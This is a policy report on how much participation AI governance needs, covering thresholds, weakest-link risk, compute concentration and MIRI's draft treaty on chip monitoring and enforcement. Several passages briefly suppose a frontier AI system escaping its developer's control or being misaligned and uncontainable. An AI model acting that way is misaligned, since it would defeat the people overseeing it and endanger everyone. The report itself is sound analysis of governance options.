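# How Many Developers or States Must Comply for AI Governance to Work

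## What it means for enough developers or states to comply

Governments, researchers and some AI companies have proposed limits on the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A typical limit caps the size of the computer runs used to train new models, or halts the largest runs for a few years. Its supporters can't count on every developer to accept it, so the practical question is whether it achieves anything when most accept and some refuse.

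Suppose ten companies can build models at or near the most capable level, and eight of them agree not to build anything larger for two years. If the two that refuse are small and far behind, the halt probably delays larger models by most of the two years. If one of them is the leader, the halt may not delay larger models at all, and the leader can take customers and engineers from the other eight during the halt.

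Majority-based governance is any regime designed to work when enough actors take part, even if some do not. The required share need not be 51%. Some people believe that nearly every developer must take part, while others think a handful of leading companies would be enough. Frontier developers are the companies and state projects able to build models close to the most capable. A holdout is a developer or state that stays outside an agreement.

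Joining an AI agreement differs from majority voting inside an institution. The Council of the European Union passes most laws by qualified majority, which requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. A state that votes against such a law must still obey it because it accepted the voting rule when it joined. A country that stays out of an AI agreement has accepted no such rule, so the agreement doesn't bind it, however many other countries sign. The members can only hope that their own restraint is enough, or give the holdout reasons to join.

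### Four thresholds

"Enough" can mean several things here, and people who disagree about the number are sometimes talking about different ones.

The activation threshold is the level of participation an agreement requires before its obligations begin. Negotiators choose it and write it into the agreement, so it is the only one of the four thresholds that anyone can look up. The stability threshold is the coalition size at which no member gains by leaving. It depends on how much a member benefits inside the agreement compared with outside it, regardless of the number negotiators chose. The tipping threshold is the share of adopters beyond which the rest find it worthwhile to follow, perhaps because customers or regulators now expect the same standard from everyone. The effectiveness threshold is the share of compliance at which the regime achieves its aim, such as a given delay or cut in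 risk.

In the ten-company example, the agreement starts when six sign, and six do, so it passes its activation threshold. But if delaying the next generation of models by two years takes nine companies, the halt is in force and fails at its purpose. If each of the six would also do better by leaving unless at least eight are in, the agreement is below its stability threshold and will probably shrink. With eight signatories it would have held together, but still been one short of the effectiveness threshold of nine. If eight were also the tipping threshold, the last two companies would then have joined of their own accord, bringing the total to ten. When the tipping threshold is lower than the effectiveness threshold, it is therefore the one for an organiser to aim for.

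Each of these numbers can be a count of members or, as in several environmental and shipping treaties, a share of the regulated activity. A threshold based on shares is called a weighted threshold. For AI, the obvious weight is compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models, which is supplied mainly by specialised chips.

### Joining and complying

Activation thresholds are based on participation (joining an agreement), but an agreement's effectiveness depends on compliance (doing what it requires), which is possible without joining.

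In Europe, signing a code of practice on AI is already distinct from complying with the law. The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. Providers may also demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reported that Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI said they would follow the code and that Meta declined. Meta's explanation was that Europe "is heading down the wrong path on AI," as quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The Act still binds Meta. The number of signatories may therefore differ from the number of companies that comply, because Meta could meet its duties in some other way and a signatory could fall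 short.

States can also join an agreement before it obliges them to do anything. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China proposed, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had only just become the first of them to approve the agreement at home, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Even if all 38 approved it, they would be committing to little restraint. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the aim as promoting cooperation, governance and healthy development. The body's working priorities are building AI capacity in poorer countries, matching suppliers with users and supporting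 the United Nations, and they include no cap that a member could break.

A regime with real limits would need someone to check compliance. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) listed compliance monitoring as a function that an international AI body might perform, separate from setting standards or helping members apply them. They named giving states a reason to participate as a further challenge. They also expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult, which suggests that a failure to comply after signing would be hardest to detect among the largest powers.

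### Why the kind of harm matters

Some harms add up across actors, such as the electricity that training runs consume and the volume of AI-written spam. If ten developers each cause a tenth of the harm, each one that complies removes a tenth, so an agreement with seven members removes seven tenths as much harm as one with all ten.

Other harms need only one source. A single model without safeguards could help somebody make a pathogen, and a single developer could lose control of its system. Economists call protection against such harms a weakest-link good, because its quality depends on whoever does least. If each holdout has an independent chance *p* of causing the disaster over some period, and there are *m* holdouts, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. The table gives this chance for ten equal developers, on the generous assumption that a developer that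 complies poses no risk.

| Developers complying, out of ten | Additive harm remaining | Chance of disaster if *p* is 5% | Chance of disaster if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 50% | 23% | 97% |
| 8 | 20% | 10% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When each holdout is fairly unlikely to cause the disaster, partial compliance works almost as well as it does for additive harms, and compliance by half the developers removes a little under half the risk. When each holdout is dangerous in itself, the first five developers to comply barely reduce the risk, and the tenth reduces it as much as the other nine combined. Whether one holdout ruins everything therefore depends on *p*, the chance that any given holdout causes the disaster. Someone who thinks the next generation of models has a 50% chance of catastrophe per developer should want nearly all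 ten to comply, while someone who puts it at 5% has good reason to accept a coalition of eight.

Real developers don't pose equal or independent risks. A holdout well behind the frontier may have a *p* close to zero, so the table may understate how well a partial agreement works. Misuse has the opposite effect, because a person who wants help with a weapon will go to whichever capable model still lacks safeguards. The danger from each remaining holdout therefore rises as the others comply.

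A state that complies fully remains exposed to risks from states that do not. Ho and colleagues pointed out that people can access AI products from abroad and that the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders. They concluded that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it.

### Who would have to be counted

Diplomats usually measure participation by counting states. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) cited a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred were party to none. This is poor representation, but it is less clear that it matters for restraining frontier models because, as Chesterman also argued, a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards.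 States still have a great deal of power over those companies, but only a few states have such companies to regulate.

One way to count the companies is by the size of their models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above that threshold, made by twelve developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, and the rest came from Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Inflection, Mistral, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Seven of the twelve developers have parent companies headquartered in the United States, three in China, one in France and one in Saudi Arabia.

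The count of twelve developers is uncertain. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models belong on the list, and where it inferred training compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The count depends even more on where the threshold is set. Five of the twelve developers have no listed model above 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so roughly doubling the threshold would leave seven. At 10<sup>26</sup>, only Anthropic and xAI have a model with a listed estimate that high, though several of OpenAI's and Google's largest models have no estimate. The safety chapter of the EU's code was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, and its drafters noted in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that 10<sup>25</sup> had suited a time when only a handful of models exceeded it. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers more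 companies that are nowhere near the frontier, so an agreement that used it to define "all developers" would need more and more signatures.

Counting by compute gives yet another list, which depends on whether one counts users or owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimates were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's superintelligence lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, with Google DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, which would give the five a little over a third of it. Epoch AI also judged that frontier developers probably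 do not use most AI compute, although their share is rising.

Ownership of compute is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Only Google and Meta are in both groups of five. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from cloud companies. An agreement among the owners would cover about twice as much compute as one among the developers. The owners could carry it out by refusing to host oversized runs, even if OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign. Manufacturing is the most concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

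According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Chinese figure is less certain than the American one. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque, and some tallies leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a Chinese stock of about 2 million, or 12% of Stanford's world figure, so smuggling changes the global distribution very little.

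All of these shares go out of date quickly. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so more than two thirds of it is less than a year old. If a country kept all its chips but bought no more for a year, its share would fall by more than two thirds.

### Two coalitions measured five ways

Comparing two groups of countries shows how much the choice of unit matters. The first is the United States and China, supposing they had reached an agreement by themselves. The second is the 29 founding signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which include China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists them all. The population and GDP shares below are approximate sums of national figures for 2024, with GDP at market exchange rates.

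| Share of world total | United States and China | 29 founding signatories |
|---|---|---|
| UN member states (193) | 1% | 15% |
| Population | 22% | 37% |
| GDP | 43% | 25% |
| Developers with a model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations (12) | 83% | 25% |
| AI compute | about 82% | at least 10%, well under 28% |

The signatories outnumber the other group by fifteen to one but have at most a third as much compute. The compute figure for the 29 is a range because the published split covers only the United States and China. The 28 signatories other than China hold some part of the remaining 18%, which they share with Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else. The GDP comparison also depends on the method used. After adjusting for differences in local prices, the two groups have nearly equal GDP, each with about a third of world output.

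China is in both columns. Without it, the signatories in the second would still be 15% of the world's states, but they would have only 19% of its population, 8% of its GDP and none of the twelve developers. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, observed that most members still have limited technological capabilities.

Even population share, the measure most favorable to the organization, needs care. SESEC relayed a Chinese estimate that the organization's 37 members, after eight more countries had joined, cover nearly half of the world's population. The national figures add up to about 40%. India, with close to 18% of the world's population, would have brought the total above half, but it did not join, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained*.

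The unit used to set a treaty's threshold determines who can block it. If an AI treaty took effect once half of the UN's 193 members had ratified it, 97 ratifications would be enough, and all of them could come from countries without any of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list. As many as 189 members could ratify the treaty before it covered any of those developers. If the treaty instead required ratification by countries holding 30% of world compute, it could not take effect without the United States, because all other countries together hold about 28%.

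The share of compute an agreement covers is a poor measure of the danger from holdouts, because what a holdout can build depends on how many chips it has, not on its share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that one million H100-equivalents could support dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A holdout with 1% of the world's compute has about 171,000, enough for several. Covering the other 99% would be close to complete success against an additive harm, but it would leave the holdout with all the compute it needed for a harm that one model of that size could cause.

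## The case that nearly every developer must comply

Because even a holdout with very little of the world's compute might be able to build a dangerous model, many people conclude that restraint is close to useless unless almost every developer complies. The argument has three premises:

1. One sufficiently dangerous AI system harms everyone, wherever its developer is.
2. Developers outside an agreement can build such a system.
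3. The most cautious developers are the likeliest to comply, so those who stay outside are less careful than average.

It follows that a partial agreement restrains the developers who posed the least danger and leaves everyone's safety to the rest.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed that states agree to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. It wrote that one incautious project outside the agreement could "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states." The people running the project need not mean harm, and according to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Global vulnerability*, an introduction to the field, "a single actor with good intentions" may be enough.

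Whether holdouts could build such a system depends partly on how far behind they are. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues on MIRI's governance team guessed that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months, and a halt by the United States and China a couple of years.

Cautious developers are likely to comply first, because believing in the danger gives them a motive both to build carefully and to sign an agreement. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, pointed out that an actor who doesn't believe in the danger may rush ahead whatever anyone else does. Such an actor may not even want an agreement that slows everyone down.

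### Dykes and diseases

Economists studied this kind of problem long before anyone connected it to AI. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, introduced the weakest-link good as a special case of a public good, something everyone enjoys whether or not they helped provide it. Brooks retells the main example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The inhabitants of a low-lying island called Anarchia each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The rising sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so the extra height of the other dykes is wasted.

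The economist Scott Barrett applied the idea to states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). If one country fails to eliminate a disease, the effort to eradicate it fails. Campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had failed, and only the smallpox campaign had succeeded by then. Barrett thought a treaty might be the wrong tool for such goods, because they require every state to participate and states are free not to join a treaty.

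Hirshleifer himself was fairly hopeful, finding that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than they do ordinary public goods. Brooks reproduces a two-person version in which building a dyke costs each islander 1 and brings each a benefit of 2, but only if both build. If one islander builds, the other nets 1 by building too and 0 by not building, so neither gains by leaving the work to the other.

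Countries faced similar incentives with smallpox, since the last one to eliminate the disease would no longer have to pay for vaccination. Eradication took about $100 million in international assistance and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Even so, Barrett (2007) concluded in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the effort "very nearly failed," because some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease and the others were slow to pay for help.

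A halt on AI development is probably harder to sustain than either, because a developer who breaks it may expect to profit. AI Impacts (2016) applied a later classification of Barrett's to AI. The classification has a separate category, mutual restraint, for goods that countries supply by not doing something, such as not testing nuclear weapons. A halt fits that category better than the one that covers the dykes.

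How much a holdout expects to gain depends on what it believes. Carlsmith gives the example of a country that puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country does better by racing if its rival races, but if its rival holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so it may well prefer to hold back too. Like the islanders, it would do its part if it trusted the others to do theirs. Dasdan (2025) calls this a problem of assurance in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, but considers it plausible, though unproven, that frontier developers gain by defecting whatever the others do.

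A country that believes the risk is near zero has no such reason to hold back. The holdouts hardest to persuade may therefore be those that sincerely disagree about the danger.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that sincere disagreement alone can cause harm, even among people who want only the common good. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 one landowner did, thinking that a few would do little harm, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

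Their model has *N* agents, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Each agent estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each agent has an independent chance *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of making the mistake, and the chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. The group acts too often even though no agent is greedy or biased, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone.

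Agents who understand this can correct for it. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally likely beforehand, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but each of four agents should act only on an estimate above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* criticises people who treat the curse as a flaw that affects any group of agents, rational or not. But an AI developer will make this correction only if it treats its rivals' restraint as evidence that it has misjudged the danger, rather than as a sign of their timidity.

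The model also fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it. In practice, a developer may go ahead because it expects its own system to be safer than a competitor's.

The curse also applies to vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory has ratified it, which leaves the decision to the most pessimistic signatory. With the same numbers reversed, a treaty with a true value of +1 would fail 82% of the time if ten states each had to approve it. So someone who believes that nearly every developer must comply still has good reason not to require every state to ratify a treaty before it takes effect.

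### What the numbers support

This is the formula used earlier for the risk from holdouts, where *p* was each holdout's chance of causing a disaster. The table again uses a *p* of 5%. The middle column applies if failures are independent, as before. The right-hand column applies if all the developers rely on the same safety method, which works for all of them or none.

| Unrestrained developers | Chance of disaster, independent failures | Chance of disaster, shared failures |
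|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

If failures are independent and each developer has a 5% chance of causing disaster, compliance by 18 developers out of 20 removes about 85% of the risk. That is a strong case for partial compliance if the remaining risk of about 10% is acceptable, but Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who would tolerate only 1% could not allow even one such holdout, but could allow ten if each had a 0.1% chance of causing disaster. The share of developers that must comply therefore depends on how much risk one is willing to accept as well as on *p*.

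Developers use similar methods and hire from one another, so their failures are probably related. That makes the total risk lower than the formula gives, but makes partial compliance less useful. If failures are fully shared, 19 developers out of 20 can comply without reducing the risk. The true figures are presumably somewhere between those in the two columns.

Differences in care matter even more, and they can make an agreement with fewer signatories the more effective one. Suppose that two developers out of ten each have a 20% chance of causing a disaster and the other eight each have a 1.25% chance, which keeps the average at 5%. If none complies and failures are independent, the risk of at least one disaster is 42%. That risk falls to 36% if only the eight careful developers comply, and to 10% if only the two reckless ones do.

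### How non-parties weaken an agreement

A holdout can also do damage without building a dangerous system itself. MIRI listed several ways in which states outside its proposed agreement could undermine it:

- Few researchers can advance frontier AI, so a country outside the agreement gains a lot if even a handful of them move there.
- Members can secretly move research to places that nobody monitors. The possibility alone damages trust between them.
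- Work on chips and algorithms continues outside, which lowers the number of chips that a dangerous system requires. MIRI thought a state with little compute would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way.
- Firms outside pay no compliance costs and can undercut firms inside. The disadvantaged firms then lobby their own governments against joining.
- Members must monitor even harmless non-parties. The cost is heaviest early on, when there are many states to watch and few members to share the work, and it weighs most on small countries.
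- If a non-party makes a dash for superintelligence and members doubt they can stop it, they may abandon the agreement and race as well.

Holdouts become more dangerous as researchers move to them and algorithms improve, which raises the effectiveness threshold. Monitoring costs and outside competitors that undercut members' firms give members a reason to leave, which affects whether the coalition reaches its stability threshold. As more states join, there are fewer outsiders to monitor and fewer places for researchers and firms to go. These problems are therefore serious for a coalition of five states but much smaller for a coalition of a hundred.

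MIRI argued that a coalition in control of advanced chips could stop dangerous projects elsewhere, and it did not conclude that every state has to sign. In this report's terms, it wants nearly universal compliance but would accept partial participation.

### A worldwide treaty or no pause at all

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same premises. Scher and colleagues use them to argue for a worldwide agreement: "For a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries." They expect that the United States and China could persuade nearly all other states to join and could suppress dangerous development in the rest. Many people in the industry also want governments to act together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief among American AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no company can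 risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development.

Other people use the premises to argue against stopping. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarised the blogger Scott Alexander's worry that criticism of AI progress would mostly discourage the careful companies, and then "the reckless ones will get there first." In February, Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Anthropic still recommends measures for the whole industry, but it will not commit to following them unilaterally.

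GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* noted another reason for the change. Under the old policy, reaching a higher capability level could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

Anthropic's position also casts some doubt on the premise that cautious developers are the most likely to comply. A cautious developer that accepts the argument has a reason to keep building until the others agree to stop, so the coalition may have to be fairly large before cautious developers join. The argument is about one developer pausing alone, so it is much weaker against a halt by eight developers out of ten, particularly if the eight include the leaders.

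*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* applies the argument to states and compares the worst outcome of each choice. A state that pauses while its adversary defects faces "unrecoverable strategic subordination," but a state caught defecting faces a finite penalty. This favours defecting only if the defector's own system is unlikely to cause the catastrophe. By Carlsmith's figures, the system has a 50% chance of causing it.

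*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that even a worldwide pause would do more harm than good, because the global institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. This objection becomes stronger as the share of developers or states that must comply rises, since the last few holdouts are the most likely to need coercion. Anyone who thinks 100% compliance is necessary, rather than 80%, has to explain how to stop those holdouts instead of leaving them alone.

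### Where the argument is weaker

Getting nearly every developer to comply does not necessarily require nearly every country to take part, because only a few countries have a frontier developer. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) stressed that the leading developers and states have disproportionate power over whether development is safe. For now, there is little direct danger if the other states do not take part. They matter more because researchers and companies could move there.

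Those who comply may also be able to protect themselves from some holdouts. Brooks objected to Hirshleifer's island example that a nervous inhabitant could build a dyke around all of their own land instead of just along the coast. This would cost more, but it would work whatever the neighbours did. States can similarly protect themselves against AI-assisted attacks by stockpiling vaccines and securing their computer networks. The objection has little force against MIRI's argument, which is about a superintelligence that nobody could contain.

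The argument also doesn't apply to additive harms such as electricity use, although holdouts can offset part of the reduction. Barrett called this trade leakage. When countries cut their pollution, their industry's costs rise, so some of the polluting activity moves elsewhere. If seven of ten equal developers stopped and the other three took over half of their activity, the harm would fall by 35% instead of 70%.

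The most important objection is that a delay can be valuable even if holdouts eventually catch up. Carlsmith roughly estimated that a year's delay has to reduce the risk from misaligned AI by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, even accounting for deaths from other causes and the risk of other global catastrophes during that year.

That estimate assumes that everyone obeys the halt. Under a partial halt, the holdouts may be the ones who eventually build the most capable models, so the delay reduces the risk only if they adopt the safety methods that others have developed by then. If they don't, the same disaster is just as likely but happens later.

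## The case that the states controlling advanced chips are enough

Some people accept that almost every developer must stop, but think a few states could bring this about. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a handful of countries can make those chips or already own many of them. If those countries halt development at home and refuse to supply anyone else, developers elsewhere won't have the hardware to build a dangerous model, even if they want to. MIRI is counting on this kind of coalition.

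On this view, the threshold is a list of states that must join, rather than a percentage. A Dutch company is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a coalition without the Netherlands would have much more trouble stopping an outsider from equipping its own chip factory. Yet a threshold weighted by compute would be almost as easy to reach without the Netherlands, because the country owns little of the world's compute.

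### The chip supply chain

An AI chip starts as a design, which a factory prints onto silicon as billions of transistors. Printing the smallest transistors requires a lithography machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light. The finished processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Manufacturers then package the processor and memory together, test them and assemble them into servers.

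| Step | Leading companies | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other US firms | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with about 90% of the most advanced processors | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Most AI chips come from one family of TSMC's manufacturing processes, which Scher and colleagues thought only two or three plants could run, so inspectors would have few sites to watch. The United States also has some influence over production steps abroad. Wilson Sonsini's *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* described a 2025 plan that covers foreign-made items relying on US technology and calls for allies to align their export controls.

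China is trying to replicate every step. MIRI called its progress slow, although Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that an emerging Chinese supply chain was already producing some notable AI chips. According to the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, smuggled chips probably make up about a third of China's stock. This suggests that Chinese factories can't yet meet demand. China's developers seem to be much closer to the frontier than its chipmakers are. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) put the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

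A coalition that controlled the whole chain could refuse to sell outsiders chips or the equipment for making them, and it could monitor what they ran on rented chips. These controls would work slowly on chips that outsiders already own. The United States and China hold about 82% of the world's AI compute, which leaves roughly 3 million H100-equivalents elsewhere. MIRI expects outsiders' stocks to shrink over a few years as chips break down and become obsolete. In the meantime, a holdout with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need less than three hours for a training run of the size that Scher and colleagues want to ban. MIRI therefore considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join, even if they make none.

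An AI agreement would therefore need at least the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, plus any other country with a large stock of chips. Taiwan would have trouble signing, because China claims it as its own territory and most states do not recognise it. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors. It could likewise comply with an AI agreement without formally joining.

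### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues turned this view into a draft treaty of fifteen articles. The United States and China would found the coalition and make up its Executive Council, which could later add other states. The council would act only when both members agreed. A technical body would run the monitoring and adjust the detailed limits, but either council member could veto its decisions.

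*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 15-member council. Five seats went to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states, and most decisions needed only a majority. Every party also had one vote in a separate conference that set overall policy. The later draft gives those powers to two named states.

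The treaty's main limit is a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU threshold for systemic risk. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025, so the ban would keep new training runs well below the frontier. Developers could keep running existing models but could train each one for no more than 10<sup>23</sup> additional operations. They would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but not for smaller runs.

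Members would also restrict research into better training algorithms and more efficient chips, which could undermine these limits, as MIRI's *Summary* explains.

To enforce the limits, members would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would rarely affect hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they are. The cutoff is based on how long an illegal training run would take on clusters of different sizes. The last column of the table shows how soon after the agreement begins governments should have found clusters of each size.

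| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

A cluster of 9,000 chips could finish a banned run in about a day and a half, well before its day 10 deadline. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to locate clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement begins. They expect clusters above 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find from their size and power use, and those below 100 to be quite difficult. But the draft treaty gives members only 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips, which looks optimistic compared with the two years in this schedule.

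#### Inducements and penalties

Under MIRI's proposal, countries that join could buy AI chips, with approval as the default. Buying the equipment to make chips would require the consent of both council members, because Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build its own supply chain and then leave. Members would also get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and wealthier members would help poorer ones with monitoring costs. Countries that stay out could not normally buy chips or manufacturing equipment. They could still rent monitored chips in member states, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too if necessary.

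If that isn't enough, members could ban imports of outsiders' AI services and impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft authorises "Protective Actions" against any state trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. These include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. Members would promise not to retaliate against any such measured action, even one on their own territory.

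#### How it would start, and how a member could leave

Scher and colleagues don't expect states to sign all of this at once, and describe one possible path to it. First, the United States and China would jointly renounce certain uses of AI, such as being the first to launch a cyberattack on power grids or hospitals, and would start tracking chips. Next, they would set up secure lines of communication and notify each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits while testing ways to verify them. Other countries would begin making commitments at this stage, and the treaty would follow.

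Several of the treaty's deadlines run from the day it enters into force, but no article specifies which states must ratify it first. In practice it could not operate without the United States and China, since both must approve council decisions and mid-sized training runs. The treaty leaves open whether those two should wait for Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. If they start alone, they give up frontier training before they have secured the chip supply chain, but waiting would let any of the other three delay the halt.

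The treaty would have no end date. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests", a phrase from older arms treaties. During the notice period it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and afterwards it would still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the NPT.

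The United States has 72% of the world's AI compute, so it is hard to see who could hold it to these terms. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters, or new chips could require regular permission from several countries to keep working.

### Reaching every country without every signature

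MIRI can demand nearly universal compliance while accepting partial participation because a country without chips complies whether it wants to or not.

Suppose ten countries could host a dangerous project, and six join the agreement. Three of the others have few chips and can't buy more, while the tenth has 100,000. Participation is 60% and compliance could be 90%, but if one country is enough to cause the harm, the agreement still fails if the tenth builds the dangerous model. The coalition must persuade that country to join or disable its chips. Whether partial adoption works therefore depends on how much the six can compel the other four to do.

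MIRI would ideally like adherence at least as high as the NPT's, which has 191 parties. But three states that never signed that treaty and one that left it have nuclear weapons, and MIRI thinks even one such failure would be unacceptable with superintelligence. It is relying on a coalition to restrain the few holdouts more effectively than the NPT's members have.

### Plan A, and NATO with China

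*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) also begins with the United States and China, but would let AI advance much further. Kokotajlo, Larsen and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes detailed scenarios, recommend this scenario, called Plan A, and stress that it isn't a prediction. In it, the two countries make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

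Under Plan A, AI development continues for several years after the deal. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI systems improve rapidly in the early 2030s, and development then pauses in the middle of the decade, at about the level of human geniuses, to give researchers time for safety work. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by then, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Scher and colleagues would stop far earlier, before anyone builds systems that could automate AI research.

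MIRI wants to restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, whereas under Plan A developers publish all AI research and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Publishing this research lets governments see what every developer is doing, but it also gives the algorithms to any country outside the deal. Plan A therefore depends even more than MIRI's plan on controlling chips.

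The AI Futures Project proposes enforcing the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI hardware. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, called joint regulation by the two countries its linchpin. The project still wants the deal to grow, and Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted its recommendation of a deal "between all major world powers."

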